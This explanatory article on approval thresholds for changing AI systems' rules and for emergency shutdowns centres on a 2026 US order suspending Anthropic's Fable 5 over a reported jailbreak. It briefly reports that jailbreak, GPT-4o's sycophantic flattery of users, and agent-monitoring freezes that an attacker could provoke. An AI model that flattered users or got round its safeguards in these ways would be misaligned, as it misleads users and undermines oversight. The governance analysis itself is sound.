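# Approval thresholds for changing an AI system's rules, and emergency intervention

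## Three kinds of decision about a running AI system

An approval threshold is the number or share of decision-makers who must agree before a decision takes effect. For an AI system already in use, thresholds determine who may change the system's rules and who may interrupt it when something goes wrong. That power can belong to one officer, a committee majority, a larger majority, a government department or a public process. Some arrangements require more agreement for fundamental changes and less when danger is imminent, because a person who can act alone can act within the hour but can also make a large mistake before anyone can object.

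The United States government and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, ran into that conflict in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen for dangerous requests. The classifiers diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*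 (2026).

Two days later, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had "jailbroken" the model by prompting it in a way that got round its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. Axios counted at least five other companies that called that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a reported worry about unauthorized Chinese access.

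Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that they asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details. Some later summaries, including one from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, link the 90-minute deadline to the formal order. In the Axios timeline, the deadline was given in the telephone call, more than four hours before the order.

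At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the order from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reading of the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's warning, the public had lost access to Fable.

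Most of what is known about the government's allegations comes from people speaking outside the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In the letter, Lutnick cited legal provisions but gave no basis for the restrictions. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, but as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, it did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models were supposed to enable.

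Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the bypass as narrow. It said the researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that if everyone were held to the same standard for a recall, new releases would halt across the industry. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, which this order had not followed.

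Over the next two weeks Anthropic ran the comparison itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These are a company's tests of its own product during a dispute, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The public evidence therefore leans towards Anthropic on how narrow the bypass was, partly because the government disclosed no specific finding of its own.

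Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

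*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms, which appear in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

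Nobody could be sure on the Friday afternoon whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the danger. If Sacks was right, two weeks of consultation before the order would have left a working cyber weapon available to the public, but if Anthropic was, a few officials took a product away from its users over a fault that rival products shared.

### Rules, updates and interventions

The rules of an AI system are the written norms and settings that govern what a deployed system may do. They include the developer's published description of how the model should behave, the system prompt (standing instructions that whoever runs the model places ahead of each conversation), the safety policy, and the conditions for access. They do not include the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and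 in who may log in.

Decisions about a running system fall into three classes.

A routine update changes how the system carries out its rules without changing the rules themselves. For example, after Fable returned, Anthropic said it would keep refining the new classifier so that it flagged fewer innocent requests. The rule's aim is still to block dangerous cyber work and allow ordinary programming. Engineers make the change, measure its effect and can reverse it the following week.

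A fundamental change alters what the system is for, whom it may be used against, or who controls its rules. For example, Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense earlier in 2026, the company asked in contract negotiations that Claude not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Dropping either limit would be a fundamental change even if it meant editing a single line. An edit's length and technical difficulty are poor guides to which kind of change it is.

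An emergency intervention is a fast action on a running system: slowing it down, disabling one capability, rolling back to an earlier version, suspending it or shutting it down. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos on the night of 12 June is an example. An intervention need not change the written rules. It interrupts the system, and the people in charge then decide whether the old rules are adequate for when it restarts.

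In practice these classes overlap, as they did in June. The emergency ended on the 30th, but the settlement also covered future models. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with time to test both before broad release. This is arguably a fundamental change, because it alters who takes part in the run-up to a release, and the two sides worked it out while the company's best products were off the market or only partly back. Anthropic presents the promise as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation and may well have agreed to it anyway, but nobody would choose to settle a lasting rule in those circumstances.

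It matters who decides which class a decision belongs to, because an officer who may act alone only in an emergency always has a reason to treat situations as emergencies.

### Counting agreement

The terms for approval thresholds come from committees and legislatures, and a small example illustrates most of them. Suppose a developer has a committee of twelve make decisions about its system's rules.

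A simple majority of the whole twelve-member committee is seven votes. A supermajority rule requires more, such as eight votes (two thirds) or nine. A higher threshold also gives more power to members who object. Raising it from seven votes to nine reduces the number who must withhold their votes to block a change from six to four.

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. Suppose a committee of twelve has a quorum of eight, and a change requires two thirds of those voting. If only eight members vote, six can carry the change, which is less than a majority of the committee. If the rule instead requires two thirds of the whole membership, eight must agree however many attend. Anyone comparing the thresholds of two organisations therefore needs to know whether each fraction applies to those voting or to all members.

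In an emergency, the quorum is usually harder to meet than the approval threshold, because people who would agree may be asleep, on an aeroplane or out of signal range. This is one reason organisations give emergency powers to a single named officer, or to any two from a list.

The June order, which Lutnick signed, came close to a threshold of one. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports his explanation that the State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but need not formally sign off when the bureau sends an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The bureau's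 quicker instrument therefore requires less agreement. Other officials did take part informally. According to Digital Today, the Treasury Secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff had met in haste after Amazon's warning, but this did not mean that their consent was required.

A rule is entrenched if changing it requires a harder procedure than the ordinary one. For example, if the committee of twelve can rewrite most of the safety policy with seven votes but needs nine to drop the ban on autonomous weapons, the ban is entrenched. A well-known weakness is that seven members can repeal the nine-vote requirement and then drop the ban, unless repealing the requirement also takes nine votes.

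Two further devices apply mainly to emergencies. The first is an expiry date, or sunset, on which a measure lapses unless somebody renews it. To keep the measure in force past that date, the authority that imposed it has to make its case again, whereas an emergency measure without an expiry date lasts until the authority lifts it. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so his department controlled the timing of the return.

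Later review means that a court, a legislature or an independent body examines an emergency action after it has taken effect. A short emergency can end before this review has properly begun. The June order received some review, with little result. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that it dropped the case once access returned, which left its claim undecided.

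### What makes such a decision legitimate

A decision is legitimate when someone with authority makes it, follows a known procedure, and gives reasons that the people affected can examine. A legitimate decision can still be wrong, as when a properly constituted committee publishes its reasons and keeps a dangerous system running. An official without authority can also make the correct decision to shut a system down. The same three conditions apply to a company's decisions about its own product, although the company's authority comes from ownership and contract.

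Lawmakers take months or years to create a power that fits a new problem, so an official who has to act within an afternoon uses powers that already exist. Lutnick relied on two, which are described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

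The law was an awkward fit in several ways. Lutnick applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreign person. He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology wasn't transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be odd if they already covered it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export theory "a considerable stretch". The question remains open because the Legion suit is no longer pending.

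The most visible loss in a fast decision is procedure, because skipping steps is what makes it fast. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation and give other people the chance to catch errors. A possible error soon emerged in the ban, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that keeping the model's weights from such employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. Lutnick exempted those employees from the requirement for Mythos 5 in his second letter, two weeks after the first, but a colleague in another department who read a draft might have raised the problem on the first day.

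Four representatives, two from each party, also raised this in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions. They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for naming an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed the authority to bypass that process.

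Decisions made in a day are poorly explained because the evidence gathered for them is thin and often oral. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. A government can have a legitimate reason to say little, since publishing a working jailbreak would let anyone use it. That reason weakens once the developer has blocked the technique, but the government's reasoning remained unclear after the controls had ended. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre agree that Fable's old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot tell how those two accounts fit together without seeing the assessment.

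### Four views on who should act

People disagree about who should hold these powers. Some want more serious changes to require wider agreement, so that changing a fundamental rule takes a supermajority while a routine update needs only an engineer's approval. Others would leave both rule changes and emergencies to the developer, which has the staff and controls to act at once. A third group would let government order a system stopped and have the order reviewed afterwards. Congress is now debating such a power, and members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. A fourth group would allow emergency action only within limits set in advance, such as the evidence test and expiry date that the Atlantic Council proposed after the Fable order.

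## Require more agreement for more serious changes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic argument for graduated thresholds, which require more agreement for more serious decisions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagined people choosing their group's decision rules before knowing what decisions it would face. Each person expects two kinds of disadvantage from belonging to the group.

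An approval threshold affects two costs for each member of a group. The first, which Buchanan and Tullock called the external cost, comes from decisions that other members impose on her against her will. It is highest when any single member can act for everybody, and it falls to zero under unanimity because she can then refuse. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which includes meetings, persuasion, concessions and delay. It rises with every additional person whose consent the group needs, and it rises steeply near unanimity, where each of the last few hold-outs can demand something in return for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

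The best threshold depends on the kind of decision because both costs do. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established personal or property rights, and would accept much less agreement for everyday decisions. They did not treat simple majority as special. They also thought people with opposed interests could agree on these thresholds in advance. If a developer's committee sets its thresholds in January, neither the head of safety nor the head of sales knows who will be outvoted in June, so both have a reason to want protection against the worst outcomes.

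An illustration with invented costs shows how the threshold moves. Let x be the share of members who must agree, from 0 to 1. Suppose the external cost is a(1 − x)² and the cost of reaching agreement is bx². The number a measures how badly an unwanted decision would hurt. The number b measures how expensive agreement is, including any harm that builds up while members deliberate. The total is:

C(x) = a(1 − x)² + bx²

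The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −2a(1 − x) + 2bx = 0, or x = a/(a + b).

- If the two costs weigh the same (a = b), the best threshold is 1/2.
- If an unwanted decision is three times as costly as agreement (a = 3b), it is 3/4, or nine votes on a committee of twelve. Dropping a ban on autonomous weapons might belong here.
- If delay makes agreement twice as costly as an unwanted decision (b = 2a), it is 1/3, or four votes of twelve.

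Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without fitting equations to them. The squares here are used only for convenience, and other curves would give other fractions. But for any pair of curves in which one cost falls and the other rises, the threshold goes up with a and down with b.

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so urgency alone doesn't justify a low threshold. In June, officials had one afternoon to guess both numbers: how much harm each hour of delay might do, and how much users would lose if the order against Fable and Mythos was a mistake.

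The model also assumes that the people harmed by a decision belong to the group that makes it. This assumption can fail for AI, because a developer's committee can unanimously approve a change that harms millions of users who have no vote. This is one reason some developers have asked members of the public to help write their AI systems' rules.

### When a third of the votes is enough

A threshold below one half would be unworkable for writing rules. If any four members of a twelve-member committee could change the safety policy, four could ban a use in the morning and a different four could validly permit it that afternoon. Any threshold above one half prevents this, because any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member.

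Suspending a system avoids the problem because two separate groups of four that vote to suspend it cannot conflict with each other. The vote leaves the written rules unchanged, and if the four were wrong, the committee can usually restart the system the next day.

Restarting the system needs a higher threshold than stopping it, and the committee also needs a rule to limit repeated stops. Suppose four votes can stop the system and seven can restart it. After a seven-to-five vote to restart, four of the five members who lost could stop it again that evening. The rule could bar a second stop based on the same evidence, or end a stop after three days unless seven members renew it.

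If any four of twelve members can stop a system, it keeps running only while at least nine are willing to leave it on. So anyone who thinks a dangerous deployment should need nine votes to start has a reason to let four votes stop it.

The argument for a low threshold is much weaker when a stop can't be undone or when people depend on the system. The June order interrupted everyone using Mythos, including cyber-defenders. If a hospital relied on a model to monitor patients, an unnecessary suspension could do as much harm as a late one, and a threshold of one third would be hard to defend.

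### Votes as protection against error

Buchanan and Tullock mainly considered people who want different things. In an emergency, members often want the same thing but disagree about the facts. A threshold then serves to filter out mistakes, an idea that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on juries.

Suppose twelve judges assess an alarm independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Each votes to act 80% of the time in a real emergency and 20% of the time when nothing is wrong. In a real emergency, the chance that at least nine vote to act is about 79%, the sum of the chances of exactly nine, ten, eleven and twelve votes (23.6%, 28.3%, 20.6% and 6.9%). The same calculation gives the other figures.

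| Votes needed to act | Acts in a real emergency | Acts when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 80% | 20% |
| Any one of the twelve | over 99.9% | 93% |
| Any four of the twelve | over 99.9% | 21% |
| Seven of the twelve | 98% | 0.4% |
| Nine of the twelve | 79% | 0.006% |

Letting any one of twelve people stop a system is very different from giving that power to one named officer, because somebody among the twelve will nearly always think there is an emergency. Requiring four of the twelve to agree leads to false alarms about as often as relying on the single officer, and misses almost no real emergencies if the organisation can reach enough people in time. Requiring nine to agree almost never leads to a mistaken stop, but it misses real emergencies about as often as the single officer does.

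Whether nine votes are better than seven depends on how common real emergencies are and how much harm each error does. If the committee hears 1,000 alarms and ten are real, moving from seven votes to nine prevents about four mistaken stops and leaves about two more real emergencies unanswered. On those numbers, nine votes are better only if missing an emergency does less than about twice as much harm as stopping by mistake. Most people would expect a missed emergency to do far more harm than that when the danger is a working cyber weapon, but the evidence on the two errors is mixed and needs separate treatment.

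The figures depend heavily on the judges being independent. If all twelve rely on the same report in one case out of ten, and so are right or wrong together in that case, the rate of mistaken action under the nine-vote rule rises from 0.006% to about 2%. Raising the threshold from seven votes to nine then reduces mistakes only from 2.4% to 2.0%, but still cuts the share of real emergencies caught from 96% to about 80%. If the judges always rely on one report, they are no better than a single judge at any threshold. The June warnings may have had the same problem. At least five other companies called officials after Amazon did, and if they were repeating Amazon's finding, their calls added very little evidence.

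A high threshold magnifies any reluctance to act that the members share. If twelve employees are all reluctant to suspend their employer's best product, each might recognise a real emergency only 60% of the time. The group would then act in 67% of real emergencies if seven votes were required, but in only 23% if nine were.

One remedy is to require agreement from different kinds of judge. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for AI agents' actions on cloud computing systems, such as deleting a server. It has seven evaluators of five kinds, including policy checkers, dependency checkers (which check what else depends on the server), and a channel to a human. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency checkers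 and the human channel also have a veto.

In an emergency, the number of approvals may change, but the agent still needs a recorded justification and a narrow permission, which typically lasts two minutes. A later review is compulsory. He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe or adversarial. They present this as a check that the mechanism works as designed, and don't claim that its policies are right. All seven evaluators receive the same file describing the proposed action, so an error in that file could mislead several of them at once. The prototype applies graded approval to individual actions, so it remains unclear how well this approach works for changing rules.

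### The case for simple majority

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae made the case for simple majority, and Michael Taylor gave a general proof. Rae imagined a committee member who doesn't know whether she will favour or oppose future proposals. She minds equally when the committee adopts something she opposes and when it rejects something she supports. She should therefore want the rule that puts her on the losing side least often, which is simple majority.

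On a committee of twelve where each member is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, a given member is on the losing side about 39% of the time when seven votes are enough to pass it. This rises to 46% when nine votes are needed, and to almost 50% under unanimity, because a higher threshold lets a minority block what the majority wants. For example, if seven members vote for a proposal and five vote against, a threshold of eight means that seven members lose instead of five.

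In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules treat voters unequally. Under a nine-vote rule, four opponents defeat eight supporters, so a vote for the existing rules counts for more than a vote to change them. The existing rules may have no special claim to that protection. An AI developer's first safety policy, for example, may have been written in a hurry by a few employees. Schwartzberg also doubts that supermajorities protect the people who need it, because any large enough minority can use the veto, including a powerful one. She would rather require delay and deliberation before constitutional change, and then let a majority decide.

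The best reply is that Rae's two disappointments are often unequal. Suppose that having an unwanted change forced on you is three times as bad as being denied a change you wanted. In a vote of eight to four, passing the proposal does 4 × 3 = 12 units of harm and blocking it does 8, so the committee should block it. At nine to three the harms are equal, so the break-even point is nine of twelve, the same three quarters that the earlier formula gave for a = 3b. The dispute is therefore largely about which decisions have such unequal harms. Dropping a ban on mass surveillance plausibly does, since the people watched can't get their privacy back, but most edits to a system prompt do not.

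This reply doesn't help when the existing rule is dangerous. If a safety policy written for a chatbot doesn't cover an agent that can run code by itself, four members can keep the gap open under a nine-vote rule. A committee could respond by requiring nine votes to loosen a safeguard and seven to tighten one. That works for a plain ban, but many changes do both. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked more dangerous requests and also interrupted more harmless programming. The records of constitutions and blockchain systems show how often high thresholds protect people and how often they leave people stuck with bad rules, so they are a better guide than either model.

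On balance, the theory supports a high threshold for a short list of changes that would be very hard or impossible to reverse, but it gives little support to a high threshold for a whole rulebook.

### Two versions of a treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed use of graduated thresholds in AI governance is in an unsigned draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement,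 and a technical body would handle definitions and inspections.

Article XIV of the draft divides revisions into two classes. The technical body may change definitions and methods unless the Council vetoes the change. Changing an article's purpose or how the agreement is governed requires an amendment, which takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. While the Council has two members, either can therefore block any amendment. Other member states can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agreement will be more flexible if few parties have to approve a change.

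A separate version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article XIV* requires a majority vote of the Council for technical changes. Any state may propose an amendment, but one third of the states must support considering it and every state must accept it. Approval is quicker if the Council recommends a proposal, which then counts as approved unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

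The paper's version makes agreement easier by requiring only the Council's approval, but other countries may then be subject to amendments they don't want. The website version instead protects every country by letting any one of them block an amendment. Its 90-day route keeps that veto but makes agreement easier, because a government that has no objection doesn't have to do anything.

The website's procedure closely resembles Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent for separating amendments from technical changes. Under the Convention, one third of the member states can call a conference to consider an amendment, and a single negative vote there defeats it. An administrative or technical change to the annexes can pass if the Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the regular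 conference of members, which also decides whether the change is really technical.

A check of that kind would be useful in the AI draft, because its technical changes could be very large. The draft lets the technical body redefine which AI research is restricted and move the line between research that governments must monitor and research they must prohibit, so a change of definition could end a field of study. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for allowing fast changes, since new algorithms could make a fixed limit obsolete. Even so, it would be safer to let any substantial group of states insist that a proposed redefinition go through the amendment procedure.

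The draft sets its lowest threshold for emergencies. Under Article XII, one state with credible evidence of a prohibited project may act alone, by sabotage, seizure or even a military strike. It must publish its reasons as soon as security allows, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Yet inspecting a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so in an urgent case a state could bomb a data centre on its own authority but could not send an inspector there. Because a bombing cannot be undone, a low threshold is harder to justify for it than for a reversible stop.

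Scher and colleagues describe the text as an illustrative example and many of its numbers as best guesses. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Who can block an update to a chip's rules

A similar choice arises when the rules are built into hardware. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could verify or enforce international rules on the chip's use. The governing states would change the rules by issuing a software update, which the processor would accept only with the right digital signatures.

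In the simplest arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs must all approve each rule change. This protects each member from rules aimed against it. But a new restriction then has to satisfy the member least worried about risk, so adding members tends to make the rules laxer as well as slower to change.

The alternative is k-of-n voting, in which an update needs k votes out of n. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update alone. If an update needs nine votes out of twelve, a state with three votes can still lose nine to three, so it needs four. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to bargain for a blocking share, because other countries could otherwise combine to slow down the chips that one country mainly uses. But they also think states might agree to do without a veto, though only if each is unsure whether it would be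 the one outvoted. This applies Buchanan and Tullock's argument to governments, and it seems optimistic for the United States and China, which can already guess who would vote against whom.

Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a current update would lock down, so nobody could keep using old rules. Normally a member who vetoes a change preserves the existing rules, which is Schwartzberg's complaint. With expiring updates, an approver who refuses to sign could switch off everyone's chips, and could demand concessions for its signature.

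Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old update when they can't agree on a new one. The number of signatures to require is hard to get right. If one were enough, a state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown. Restrictive fallback rules that still permit small computations would lower the stakes, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to be very difficult to build into early versions. The voting scheme is a proposal for hardware that does not yet exist in the form they describe.

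### Letting agents change some rules and not others

Thresholds can also depend on who is allowed to vote. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which large numbers of AI agents with different owners work together. The agents vote on operational settings such as budgets, deadlines and quality standards, and record the results in smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Only humans can change the constitutional settings, which include the minimum deposits, the quorum floors and the level of suspicious behaviour that triggers a freeze. No majority of agents can therefore rewrite the standards used to judge them.

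Software freezes an agent without a vote when the agent's reasoning strays too far from its assigned task. Ruan and Zhang expect about 2.3% of harmless checks to trigger a freeze if the measurements are normally distributed. Three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole job. Ruan and Zhang point out that an attacker could stop a job by provoking three plausible anomalies, so they would require up to six freezes for agents with a good record.

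Human adjudicators decide what happens to a frozen agent. If fewer than half of them are available and free of conflicts of interest, one senior adjudicator, named in advance, may act alone, and an audit follows automatically. Removing an adjudicator requires a vote of two thirds of the others. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven adjudicators, partly because with only three, anyone who bribed two would control the decisions and could prevent the removal of either one. Having seven makes bribery more expensive, but three allies can still protect a corrupt adjudicator, because four of his six colleagues must vote to remove him.

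Much of this emergency mechanism has not been implemented yet. Ruan and Zhang list reputation-based thresholds and measuring false alarms as future work.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws on Buchanan and Tullock in a proposal for AI agents that run buildings. In its example, an office has an ordinary rule that keeps summer temperatures between 21 and 26°C. An agent acting for the tenants can raise the upper limit by one degree just by logging its consent. The office also has an entrenched ceiling of 28°C, and changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval. Requiring each class's consent prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one.

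The example also shows that a rule can be slow to change but quick to apply. The building receives a request from the electricity grid to cut its demand and to commit within 60 seconds. The building's agent proposes to cool the offices less. A model predicts a top temperature of 27.5°C, give or take one degree, so the checking software uses the worst case of 28.5°C and rejects the plan 19 seconds after the grid's request. The agent submits a milder plan with a worst case of 27.9°C, and the software accepts it within the minute. Nobody has to vote during the event because the parties agreed on the temperature ceiling beforehand.

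Nobody has tested the scheme in a building, and Ghoroghi describes the one-degree margin as illustrative. Reducing the margin could also weaken the protection the entrenched rule gives the parties, without anyone proposing an amendment. If an engineer reduced it from 1.0 to 0.4 degrees, the worst case for the rejected plan would fall to 27.9°C, below the ceiling, although the plan would still break the ordinary limit. Ghoroghi therefore wants the margins open to audit and every change to the checking software recorded.

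## Leave changes and emergencies to the developer

Developers already hold most of the power that these schemes would divide. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI write the rules of their own systems, decide when to change them, and can interrupt a model without asking anyone outside the company. Supporters of this arrangement argue that developers are best placed to notice and repair faults. The main worry is that it also leaves a company free to loosen its own rules.

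### What a developer can see and do

A developer usually sees the evidence first, because it has the pre-release test results, the records of what the model did, and the complaints from users. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a security breach in September 2026 within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Government officials normally hear about such problems later, from someone else. In June, officials acted against Fable because of a warning from Amazon, and it was Anthropic that could check whether rival models had the same fault.

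The developer can also intervene more precisely. Lutnick's order restricted access to two whole models, whereas Anthropic eventually dealt with the reported bypass by training a classifier against it. A developer can edit the system prompt, switch off one tool, suspend particular accounts or return to an earlier version. A small intervention does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

In April 2025 OpenAI showed that a developer can reverse a change quickly but may take days to see that it should. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognized that it needed to act, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,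 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the fault before release. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Managers released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

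A government agency would be very unlikely to reverse that update within four days, so the case supports leaving this kind of repair to the developer. But the case was easy because anyone using ChatGPT could see the problem. OpenAI also lost little by reversing the update, since the older version kept the product running.

The argument is weaker when stopping is expensive, because the developer pays most of the cost of a stop while other people may bear most of the harm from continuing. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a model would cost its developer $100 million and its users $20 million, and that leaving it on might cause $2 billion of damage. If everyone's losses count, suspension is worthwhile once the chance of that damage passes 6%, since 6% of $2 billion is $120 million. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the damage, or $500 million, through lawsuits and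 lost customers, it has a financial reason to stop only when the chance passes 20%. Between 6% and 20%, it gains financially by leaving the model running, even if it judges the risk correctly.

Managers may of course care about more than money, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that some do.

### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic has the clearest published procedure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial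 stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

The policy uses the same procedure for correcting a spelling mistake and removing a central promise. It does not require a larger majority for fundamental changes, and it has no faster route for emergencies. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. The July revision corrected typing errors and also changed who receives unredacted risk reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's reason was that some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which may well be right. But narrowing an internal check is a different kind of decision from fixing a typo, and the procedure did not require the board to treat it differently.

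Anthropic does require broader agreement for some decisions under the policy. In a risk report, the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether their benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. The board and the Trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' systems already create. Acting alone, the Trust can also demand an external review of any risk report.

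This gives the Trust a veto over a certain kind of risk report, but only a right to be consulted about the policy that creates the veto. The board could abolish the veto over the Trust's objection, much as seven members of a committee can repeal a nine-vote rule that isn't entrenched. The Trust's real protection is its power to appoint directors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, leaves the final decision to management. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The same process applies to amendments, which the group reviews and leadership approves or rejects. The framework's first version, from December 2023, let staff ask the group for an urgent review when a severe risk developed suddenly, which sped up the advice but left the decision with leadership.

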